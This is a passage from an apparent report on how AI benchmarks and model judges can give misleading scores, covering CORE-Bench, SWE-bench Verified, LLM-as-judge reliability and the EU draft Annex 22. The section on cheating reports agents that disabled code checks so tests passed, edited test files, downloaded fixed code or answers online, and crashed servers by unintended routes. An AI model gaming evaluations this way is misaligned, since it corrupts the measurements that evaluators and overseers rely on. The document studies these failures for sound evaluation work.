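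On 23 December, Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, a separate version of the benchmark for the Inspect harness, introduced a partial fix that rounds the agent's answer to the precision of the reference value. An agent that reports 0.84615 now passes when the reference is 0.846, but one that reports 0.846 still fails when the reference is 0.84615. Stating the number of decimals in the question and setting a minimum tolerance would cover both cases.

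The errors went unnoticed partly because early agents were weak. When the best agent solved about a fifth of the tasks, few agents got far enough to submit a correct answer in an unexpected form. Kapoor reports that Opus 4.5 often used a correct method that differed slightly from the one the creators had in mind, and the grader marked its answers wrong.

### A correction that could only raise the score

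The team rechecked only the tasks that Opus 4.5 had apparently failed. This could raise its score but not lower it, because the team did not look for wrong answers that had passed. No other leaderboard entry has a hand-corrected score, so Opus 4.5's 95.5% is not comparable with the scores below it.

There were also errors in the other direction. In a follow-up study, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of strong agents with a language model and then by hand. They checked whether agents had solved tasks that were marked wrong, and whether they had reproduced the paper when their answers were marked right. They also checked every task for answers that an agent could read straight from files in the folder. They found 15 errors in tasks, including wrong reference answers and unsolvable tasks, and 20 tasks with shortcuts.

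The researchers' corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. Five setups score at least 97% on it, so the conclusion that agents had mastered this kind of task still held. These scores support that conclusion better than the December figure did, because the researchers looked for mistakes in both directions.

### How much of the rise came from the scaffold

The larger jump, from 42% to 78%, had nothing to do with regrading. HAL's leaderboard allows the same comparison for four Claude models, all graded automatically:

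| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |

The older Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 by four tasks in CORE-Agent but loses to it by 16 in Claude Code. Kapoor was unsure why, but guessed that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weak models and hinder strong ones.

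The v1.1 results complicate both guesses. Nadgir and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code, a gap of three tasks, compared with 16 in the old version. The two runs used different reasoning settings, and the tasks had changed since December, so the figures don't prove that the scaffold effect was small. They do suggest that the faulty tasks may have caused some of the original gap, since nobody had corrected the CORE-Agent run. The scaffold still mattered a great deal for other models. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code.

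A grader can also create the appearance of a scaffold effect where none exists. HAL ran the same models in two scaffolds on TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) attributes the gap between the scaffolds to the grader. Anyone who sees a large scaffold effect should therefore read some transcripts before explaining it.

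On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found the differences of up to 11% and 15% mentioned in the previous section. It advises evaluators to use a standard scaffold to compare models, but to use leading products such as Claude Code to find out the best that AI can do. It also warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks fitting it to the test. On this advice, the choice of scaffold depends on the intended use. Opus 4.5's score of 42% was a fair measure of how well it worked in CORE-Agent, but a poor measure of whether AI could do the task. For a decision about safeguards, the stronger scaffold is the relevant one, because attackers can choose their own tools.

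### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an earlier benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. The model then writes a change without seeing the tests, and the change must pass all of them.

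In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. A further team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

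- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. For one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
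- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with, so the rate across all 500 is probably much lower. Even so, those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If the other 418 are sound and nobody can solve the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score is 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

Some models had prior knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, but the description doesn't. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later release of the software had added that parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, in up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description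 for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions, OpenAI checked the strongest cases to make sure it had not revealed them.

Bad tests lower a model's score and memorized fixes raise it, but these errors don't cancel because their sizes vary by model. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which it had found fewer signs of memorization.

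OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the new benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

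The July audit also covered tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete fix pass. The February audit was badly placed to find these, because a reviewer who looks only at problems a model failed will rarely come across them. This fault was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI agents' review, the largest difference between the two reviews on any type of fault.

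### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

Reviewing hundreds of problems with several engineers each is expensive. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use statistics to decide which questions experts should read. They start from a standard model of test results, in which the chance that model i answers question j correctly depends only on its ability θᵢ and the question's difficulty zⱼ:

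P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

If this holds, a better model is more likely to get every question right, so results on any two questions should be positively correlated across many models. A question that strong models miss and weak models get right breaks this pattern. Truong and colleagues ranked questions by their average correlation with the others and gave experts the 50 lowest-ranked from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this worked best, the experts found real flaws in 42 of the 50.

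Many of the flaws were in the grading rather than the questions. In one question, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each, and the grader accepted $7 as the total but not $7.00. Truong and colleagues also had a language model review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and checked its verdicts by hand. They found about 30 invalid questions. The grader was at fault in about 28 of these, one question was ambiguous, and one had a wrong answer in the key.

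Other benchmarks had more problems with their answer keys. One question in a Thai exam asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but the scanning software misread the Thai numeral 7 as a 3, so none of the options was right. Faults like these can change rankings. When an earlier revision of GSM8K removed the roughly 5% of questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place.

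The method has limits for a company that writes its own test. Truong and colleagues recommend results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations, which a private benchmark won't have. A question that every model fails produces no pattern. More fundamentally, the method judges each question by how well it agrees with the rest, so a benchmark that consistently measures the wrong thing would pass. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address whether a benchmark's content suits its purpose.

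Getting anyone to act on the faults may be harder than finding them. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, described the reaction as "mixed" in Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025). Most benchmark developers agreed that measurement should improve, but they were often reluctant to commit to continuous maintenance.

### When agents find the answer instead of solving the task

Agents with tools can get the right answer without the skill a test is meant to measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used an AI tool to search its old evaluation logs for such cases and confirmed them by hand. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. Under this definition, only the effect on the measurement matters,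 not the model's motives.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found published walkthroughs and answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that the tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

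Hamin and Edelman present the percentages as lower bounds, since their tool may have missed cases. The percentages are small, but the successes aren't spread evenly across models. In CAISI's details for Cybench, GPT-5 accounts for three of the successes and o3 for one, while nine other models have none. The newer, more capable models gained most from the loophole, so it distorts comparisons between models more than the average suggests.

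CAISI reasonably left internet access on for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed, but o3 used it to download the repaired code. Internet access had a much larger effect in other tests. CAISI's *Background* reports that when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) also reports that agents looked up reference answers on Hugging Face.

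### Which faults software validation can detect

The faults in these cases are wrong code, wrong expected answers, and correct answers to the wrong question. The table groups the main examples by type of fault and lists a check that could find each one.

| Fault | Kind | Check that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Interval of zero width | Wrong code | Score a fresh human reproduction, rounded in several ways |
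| $7.00 marked wrong | Wrong code | Scripted test of the scorer |
| Thai numeral misread | Wrong expected answer | Compare the key with the original exam |
| Dataset no longer online | Wrong expected answer, because no one can now reach it | Rerun the reference solution before each use |
| Tests require an unmentioned function name | Wrong expected answer | Have an engineer write a fix from the description alone, then run the tests |
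| Answers available online | Right answer, wrong question | Block access and read transcripts |
| Fixes memorized in training | Right answer, wrong question | Question the model about the fixes |
| 42% taken as the model's full ability | Right answer, wrong question | Run a second, stronger scaffold |

Software validation can find wrong code if testers work from the intended use as well as the specification. It finds wrong expected answers less reliably. A common check on a coding benchmark is to run the original human fix and confirm that it passes the tests. The pylint fix passes because its programmer wrote the function that the tests import, so the fault appears only when someone else solves the problem independently. An independent solution takes far more work than a software test and requires people who know the subject.

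When a harness works correctly but its scores are misleading, testing it helps mainly by checking what agents can access. Testers can verify that the network is blocked and that agents can't alter the grading. CAISI saw models edit the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restored the files before grading, so the edits didn't affect the scores. Testing the harness can't reveal that a model memorized a fix months earlier.

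Transcripts provide some of the missing evidence. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI scanners built to detect four problems: access to the answer, broken tools, tasks an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. It reports verified faults in five widely used benchmarks, though the scanners missed some and their accuracy varied considerably.

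They also calculated how many clean transcripts it takes to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more. If 5% of transcripts contain a fault and a human reader notices 80% of faults, the reader has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 chance of finding one in each transcript. The chance of finding none in 75 transcripts is then 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. A scanner that catches only half the faults needs about 120 clean transcripts. The result applies to one model on one benchmark, and a stronger model may find a loophole that the earlier one missed.

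### Whether intended use already covers measurement validity

Someone trained in device regulation could argue that none of this needs a separate concept. The FDA's 2002 definition of validation already refers to user needs and intended uses. If the intended use of CORE-Bench is to estimate how well agents reproduce published research, a harness that rewards reading the answer from a file isn't fit for that use, however well its code runs. Hamin and Edelman similarly define cheating in terms of a gap between purpose and implementation. Separating the two ideas is also risky, because the engineers may assume that measurement is the researchers' job while the researchers assume that the engineers have validated the test.

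The argument works only if the written intended use is broad enough. CORE-Bench would have met the intended use "Report the share of 45 tasks that the agent solves" once the team had fixed the scorer, but that use doesn't cover research outside the 45 tasks. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes the benchmark for this limit, because every paper came from CodeOcean and so was already reproducible. Siegel and colleagues also required a README, a simple command and a running time under 45 minutes. They had already explained that they were measuring whether agents can run the code, not whether a paper's results are right, so they saw no need for irreproducible papers. That is a fair defense of the narrow use, but a journal editor who wanted to screen every submission would need to know how agents handle papers whose code doesn't run.

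Even with a complete set of test replies, a programmer can't tell whether 45 papers chosen for convenience represent science. Nadgir and colleagues therefore ran two other kinds of study. They tested agents on 19 new tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench doesn't cover, such as physics and engineering, and the best agents again scored close to 100%. They also ran a small randomized experiment in which people reproduced 20 real papers with or without an agent. Those with an agent finished about twice as fast, while a fifth of the attempts without one were unfinished at the three-hour limit. The experiment provides evidence that agents are useful, which accuracy scores alone could not show.

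Expert review can also test the scorer's definition of success. METR (2025) compared agents' results on reference tests with a manual judgment of whether a project could accept the code without substantial further work. Its reviewers looked for missing functionality and inadequate test coverage. Test coverage matters to software maintainers, but reference tests may not measure it.

The broad reading of intended use seems right as a definition, but meeting it still requires separate evidence. The hypothetical company with 300 planted security flaws could write that its test estimates whether a model would help a real attacker, and scripted tests could show that the scorer recognizes a correct answer. To show that finding planted flaws predicts finding real ones, the company would need security experts to review the tasks, and preferably a trial in which people look for unknown flaws with and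 without the model.

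## AI models as graders and the draft EU Annex 22

Scripted tests suit ordinary scoring code because the code always gives the same reply the same mark. But when a test asks whether a reply would help someone commit a crime, there is no reference answer for code to match, and experts cannot read tens of thousands of replies for every new model. Evaluators therefore often use a language model as the judge. European medicines inspectors also have to decide when to trust AI in drug factories. In July 2025 they proposed keeping language models out of critical manufacturing uses, but they have since begun to reconsider.

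### Grades that change from run to run

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so a model used as a judge can grade the same reply differently on two runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured this by running several judges three times on the same material. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the most consistent judge was Alibaba's Qwen 3, which gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Its Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.563, below the usual standard of 0.8. The same model came close to 0.8 on a summarization test, so a judge that is consistent on one task may not be on another.

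*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) found similar instability. A system made eight successive attempts at reading each of 39 tables, and a judge scored all 312 attempts three times. The three scores were identical for 68.6% of attempts, but in the worst case they differed by 25 points. The same attempts scored highest in all three rounds for only 16 of the 39 tables.

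Averaging over many items hides much of this variation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran its judge ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones. But the typical gap between neighbors in the ranking is about the same size, so MÖVE's developers advise readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers.

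Averaging can't help when a single submission has to pass or fail. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests AI agents on open research problems and passes a submission only if it meets every relevant item on a grading sheet, so one changed grade can reverse the result. The researchers therefore had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times, and compared both the individual grades and the final verdicts. For example, if a sheet has 20 items and the judge has an independent 99% chance of grading each one the same way in all four runs, the chance that no grade changes is only 82%.

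Teams can reduce random variation by grading each reply several times and taking the majority verdict. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent between runs, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time. But majority voting doesn't correct consistent errors, such as a judge always classifying a long, polite refusal as harmful advice.

Repeatability is therefore separate from accuracy. A judge that marks every reply as correct is perfectly repeatable but can't tell correct replies from incorrect ones. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small open models score each response three times, and reports separate results for how often the repeated scores matched and how well the scores agreed with human ratings.

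A judge can also change between runs for reasons its user never learns. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that a company using a model over the internet doesn't control its weights, hidden instructions or safety filters. The provider may change any of these on its own schedule, and the company can't apply change control to changes it doesn't know about.

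### What the draft annex asks for

Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator, drafted Annex 22 with PIC/S as a supplement to Annex 11, the EU's guidance on computerized systems. PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would not apply to an AI developer's harness, but one of its examples is a model that sorts products into "accept" and "reject", which is close to what a scorer does with replies.

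The draft covers only models that are static, meaning they stop learning once in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. It concludes that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Qualified staff may use these models in less critical work, but must take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

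The controls for permitted models are stricter than those most evaluation teams apply to a judge:

| Draft Annex 22 | Counterpart for a model judge |
|---|---|
| An expert in the process approves a detailed intended use, including rare inputs and subgroups | A written purpose, with separate results for each model and type of reply |
| The expert sets acceptance criteria before testing, at least as high as the performance of the process replaced | A pass mark no lower than the measured accuracy of the human graders |
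| Several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests may verify the test labels | Two experts label each reply independently |
| Nobody uses the test data during development | The sample excludes replies the team read while writing the grading instructions |
| The model may return "undecided" when its confidence is very low | Doubtful replies go to a person |
| The firm assesses every change and justifies any decision not to retest | The team tests the judge again when its version or instructions change, or when it grades a new model |

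The inspectors also advise against using generative AI to create test data or labels. A team that checks its judge against labels from another language model would need a good justification, since the two models may make the same mistakes.

Drapeau argues that several of these controls fail for language models. A manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. The probability a model assigns to its words isn't the probability that they are true, so a judge may not answer "undecided" when it should. And a model's explanation of a decision is more generated text, which may not describe how the model reached that decision.

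These objections don't apply equally to every judge. A team can download an open model, freeze it on its own machines and set it to always choose the most probable token. That removes most of the variation and all the unannounced updates, so the judge comes close to the draft's definition of static and deterministic. The draft would still exclude it by name. The judge would also keep any bias it had before, which suggests that determinism is a poor guide to whether a judge is accurate enough.

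### The agency's reconsideration

Industry objected to the exclusion. Commenting on the draft, ISPE (2025) asked regulators to allow language models in critical applications if manufacturers evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. It also argued that sorting applications into critical and non-critical oversimplifies risk, and pointed to an existing international guideline that sorts models into three levels by their impact on product quality.

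The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and when regulators met with industry in February, they had no position yet on the points raised there (EMA, 2026). By April the agency had finished reviewing the comments on Annex 22, and Paris reported that a main theme was opposition to banning specific technologies. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters were considering whether to stop asking if a model is deterministic and ask instead how it could affect product quality and patients, and how a manufacturer could reduce the risk.

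The agency held a workshop on this question, where experts presented evidence in an open session on 30 June 2026 and the drafting group reviewed it in a closed session on 1 July. EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* groups the questions into six topics, including how well guardrails catch fabricated data, whether they stay effective when a model changes, and what evidence would justify relying on them. The agency also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of industry associations, including ISPE, as leads for all six topics. These representatives know the factories well, but they also represent companies that want permission to use these models.

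The inspectors' work plan, summarized in GMP Publishing's *EMA*, targets the fourth quarter of 2026 for the annex, while EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 for publication. On 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described it as a consultation draft. The July 2025 exclusion therefore remains the published proposal but has never taken effect.

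### Validating a judge of harmful replies

The draft's controls can be applied to a judge even though the draft excludes language models. Suppose the invented company from earlier sections also tests whether its new model refuses dangerous requests. It sends the model 10,000 requests, and a judge marks each reply as harmful or harmless. Company policy allows release only if at most 2% of replies are harmful.

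The team writes down the intended use, which is to estimate the share of harmful replies from this model. It then collects 400 fresh replies. Two experts label each one without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settles disagreements.

Before running the judge, the team sets three acceptance criteria. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the lower end of its 95% interval must be at least 85%. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that the judge clears, and its lower end must be at least 90%. The judge must also give the same verdict in all three runs on at least 95% of replies. The first run gives this confusion matrix, a table that compares verdicts with true labels:

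| Experts' label | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Sensitivity is 180/200, or 90%, and specificity is 190/200, or 95%. The lower ends of their confidence intervals are about 85% and 91%. The three runs agree on 388 of the 400 replies, or 97%, so the judge passes. In the main run, the company can mark replies as "undecided" when runs disagree and send them to an expert, without asking the judge for a confidence rating.

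If the judge had failed, the team could have rewritten the judge's instructions, but could not have tested the new version on the same 400 replies. Under the draft annex, firms should record how many times they have used each test set, which would expose such reuse.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) carried out a similar check on a real judge. The study had 45 expert scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). The study then used these rates to correct the judge's results on 65,704 pairs. Because the sample had only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain by a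 factor of about eight. The study accounted for this by resampling the error rates when calculating its intervals.

### Correcting the observed rate

In the main run, the judge flags 600 of the company's 10,000 replies, an observed rate of 6%. That looks like three times the limit, but many of the flags are false alarms. The judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 5% of the harmless ones, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

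Solving this equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the company, this is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1.2%. If 118 replies are harmful, the judge flags about 106 of them and about 494 of the 9,882 harmless ones, so only 18% of its flags are right. In the validation sample, 95% of the flags were right because half of the replies were harmful.

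Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to model judges. The paper shows that an uncorrected judge tends to overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the observed accuracy is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

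They also supply a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. The company's interval runs from 0% to about 4.2%, so it can't tell whether the model meets the 2% limit, even though the judge passed its validation. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 200 harmless replies in the validation sample. With 2,000 harmless replies and the same specificity, the interval would shrink to between 0% and 2.4%, which is still inconclusive. The team should have based its validation criteria on what it needed to decide whether the model meets the 2% limit.

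Having experts read the 600 flagged replies would take less work. If they confirm 106, false alarms no longer matter, and the company only has to adjust for the harmful replies the judge missed. The estimate is 106 / 0.90, or 118 replies, with an interval from about 0.9% to 1.4%, which is below the limit.

When the target is very rare, something like this is essential. If only 10 of the company's 10,000 replies were harmful, its judge would flag nine of them along with about 500 harmless ones. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that at a rate near one in a thousand, false positives outnumber true cases unless specificity is nearly perfect. The paper applied the correction only to reports that a first filter had picked out, about 78% of which were true cases.

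Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the defects, and on one set of conversations it reported none. The formula can't correct a result of zero, because the judge may have missed every defect or there may have been none to find. If the company's judge flagged nothing, experts would have to read a random sample of the replies it cleared.

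### When the error rates differ between models

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the validation sample and in the run. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the mix of right and wrong replies differs between the two, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether a reply is correct. A judge that is also influenced by length, tone or vocabulary does not meet that condition.

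Suppose the company compares its model with a rival that explains its refusals at length. The judge mistakes some of these explanations for instructions, so it flags 10% of the rival's harmless replies, compared with 5% for the company's model. The rival is safer, with 50 harmful replies in 10,000 against 118 for the company's model. The judge flags 45 of the rival's 50 harmful replies and 995 of its harmless ones, an observed rate of 10.4%. Correcting that rate with the judge's error rates on the company's model gives 6.4%, so the rival appears more than five times as dangerous as the company's model.

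*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two MMLU-Pro subjects, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. It measured each judge with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. The invented judge above scores 0.85.

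| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

Gemma 4 judged the two models about equally well in math, but in biology it was much worse at judging Gemma 3. Mistral Large shows the same pattern, so a judge's treatment of its own model family can't fully explain this. In biology, a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

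The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any mismatch in error rates, and more so for weak judges. An error of one percentage point in specificity moves the company's estimate by just over one point when J is 0.85, but would move it by more than five points if J were 0.181. In Fiedler's simulations, the correction with shared error rates eventually did more harm than using the raw verdicts.

The safer course is to label a sample of replies from each model. With these samples, a team can also use PPI++, which adjusts the human-labeled average by the difference between the judge's rate on all the replies and its rate on the labeled ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds it more efficient than the older formula, and Fiedler finds that it works better when J is low. However, PPI++ needs separate labels for every model, which brings back much of the human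 labeling that a judge was meant to avoid.

Harmful replies to label are also hard to collect. At a true rate of 1.2%, the company would have to search about 17,000 replies from the model it is testing to find 200 harmful ones. It will probably collect harmful replies from weaker models instead, and then has to check that the judge recognizes the tested model's harmful replies as easily.

### When people are a poor reference

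All of this treats the experts' labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure, and they leave modeling disagreement to future work.

Small human error rates matter most when harmful replies are rare. Suppose an expert labels 1,000 randomly chosen replies, of which 12 are harmful. The expert finds all 12 but also labels 2% of the harmless replies, about 20, as harmful. A perfect judge would then flag only 12 of the 32 replies labeled harmful, and its measured sensitivity would be 38%. A second expert can catch careless slips, but if both experts misunderstand the same technical point, they will agree on the wrong label.

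The company should therefore measure how often its experts agree before it measures the judge, and find out why they disagree. If the instructions don't say whether a recipe with a missing step counts as harmful, rewriting them may fix the problem. If the experts understand the question and still differ, as they may about whether a joke is offensive, there is no single right label. A confusion matrix would then measure how closely the judge follows whoever settled the disputes, so it is more honest to report how often the judge agrees with each expert and how often the experts agree with each other.

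The draft annex accepts validated equipment or laboratory tests as a check on labels, and AI evaluators can sometimes use a similar test instead of relying on opinion. If a model replies with code that supposedly exploits a software flaw, running the code in a sealed environment is more reliable than asking two experts whether it looks plausible.

The draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so teams also need to know how well people do that work. Drapeau writes that most organizations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. ISPE asked for wording that requires comparable performance only where a direct comparison is possible. The comparison is fairly easy for an AI judge, because each expert can grade the sample alone and the team can compare those first grades with the settled labels. If a lone expert misses 15% of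 harmful replies, a judge that misses 10% is an improvement.

### A ban or risk-based controls

The case for the ban is that evidence from a static model remains valid because the model doesn't change after the firm tests it, and an inspector can check this without understanding statistics. This is a good argument where a model decides what happens to individual products. The correction above estimates how many replies are harmful but can't identify which ones, and knowing the average error rate doesn't help a factory that has released a bad batch.

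Drapeau replies that drug makers already control processes that vary, including biological assays and human operators. They qualify people for particular tasks and reassess them when conditions change. Drapeau would likewise qualify each combination of person, system, version and task as a unit. A reviewer would have to show, for example, that they can spot a fabricated reference under time pressure. The draft annex contains a version of this idea, since it lets firms test a model less if a trained person reviews its output and the firm monitors that person's performance.

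Human reviewers can miss an AI tool's errors when they check its outputs one at a time. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company he advised, where an AI tool proposed a risk level for each manufacturing problem and the quality team approved every proposal. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products and looked for words such as "sterile". At a packaging site, where those words rarely appear, it rated every problem low or medium. Each rating looked reasonable to the person approving it, and reviewers found the fault only when they compared several months of ratings by site.

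Risk-based controls seem better than a ban on AI judges in evaluations. Most evaluations estimate a rate, which a team can correct for the judge's errors and put an interval around. A ban would also leave many open-ended tests with either crude search patterns or very small samples, neither of which is obviously safer. The controls should still exclude some judges from the most serious decisions. If a provider can replace a judge without notice, a company can't keep that judge in a validated state, however good its last confusion matrix was. A company also shouldn't rely on a judge alone if nobody has labeled replies from the model under test.

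For a nightly check on training, a hosted judge is enough if someone occasionally reviews its grades. For a release decision, the company in the example should freeze the judge, label replies from the model it is releasing and have experts read the replies the judge flags. It should also compare the judge's grades by topic, language and reply length, because an error like the one at the packaging site would not show up in any single reply.

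## The independent quality unit

The people who built the harness have a deadline and usually believe their work is sound, which can bias them if they also run the scripted tests, label the replies and decide whether a failed check matters. Drug regulation gives part of the equivalent job to a quality unit, a group that has authority to approve or reject work and is organizationally separate from the people who produced it.

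### Two units with different powers

The rule for drug makers is 21 CFR § 211.22, published in the eCFR as *Responsibilities of quality control unit*. The unit has the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished material and the finished drug. It also approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, so the chemist with the tablet spreadsheet could not lower the limit from 95.0 to 93.0 without its approval. It can review production records for errors and check that any it finds have been fully investigated. If another company makes the drug under contract, the unit still decides whether to accept it. Its duties must be in writing, and it must follow them.

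A separate rule, the eCFR's *Production record review*, requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records. *Tasks of Quality Control Unit during Validations* describes a warning letter in which the FDA applied the same principle to validation work. The agency expected written procedures to show that the unit has authority over functions that affect product quality.

Laboratories that test the safety of new products, mostly in animals, work under Part 58. According to the eCFR's *Scope*, its purpose is to assure the "quality and integrity of the safety data" that companies file with the FDA. Section 58.35, reproduced on FindLaw, requires each laboratory to have a quality assurance unit that is "entirely separate from and independent of" the staff who direct and conduct the study. This rule applies to each study separately, so a scientist may run one study and inspect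 a colleague's. The unit keeps a master schedule of all the laboratory's studies, holds copies of the protocols, inspects work in progress, and checks that the results in the final report match the raw data.

A drug maker's quality control unit can stop a batch, but § 211.22 doesn't specify how independent the unit must be. A laboratory's quality assurance unit must by law be independent, but it can't reject a study. It reports problems to management and the study director, and signs a statement in the final report listing its inspections.

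Neither unit judges whether the science was worth doing. A quality assurance unit can confirm that a rat study followed its protocol, but not that rats are a good guide to people. In the invented company with 300 planted security flaws, a similar unit could confirm that the approved scorer produced the 47%, but not that the figure is informative about real flaws.

### Purolea and the unit that reviewed nothing

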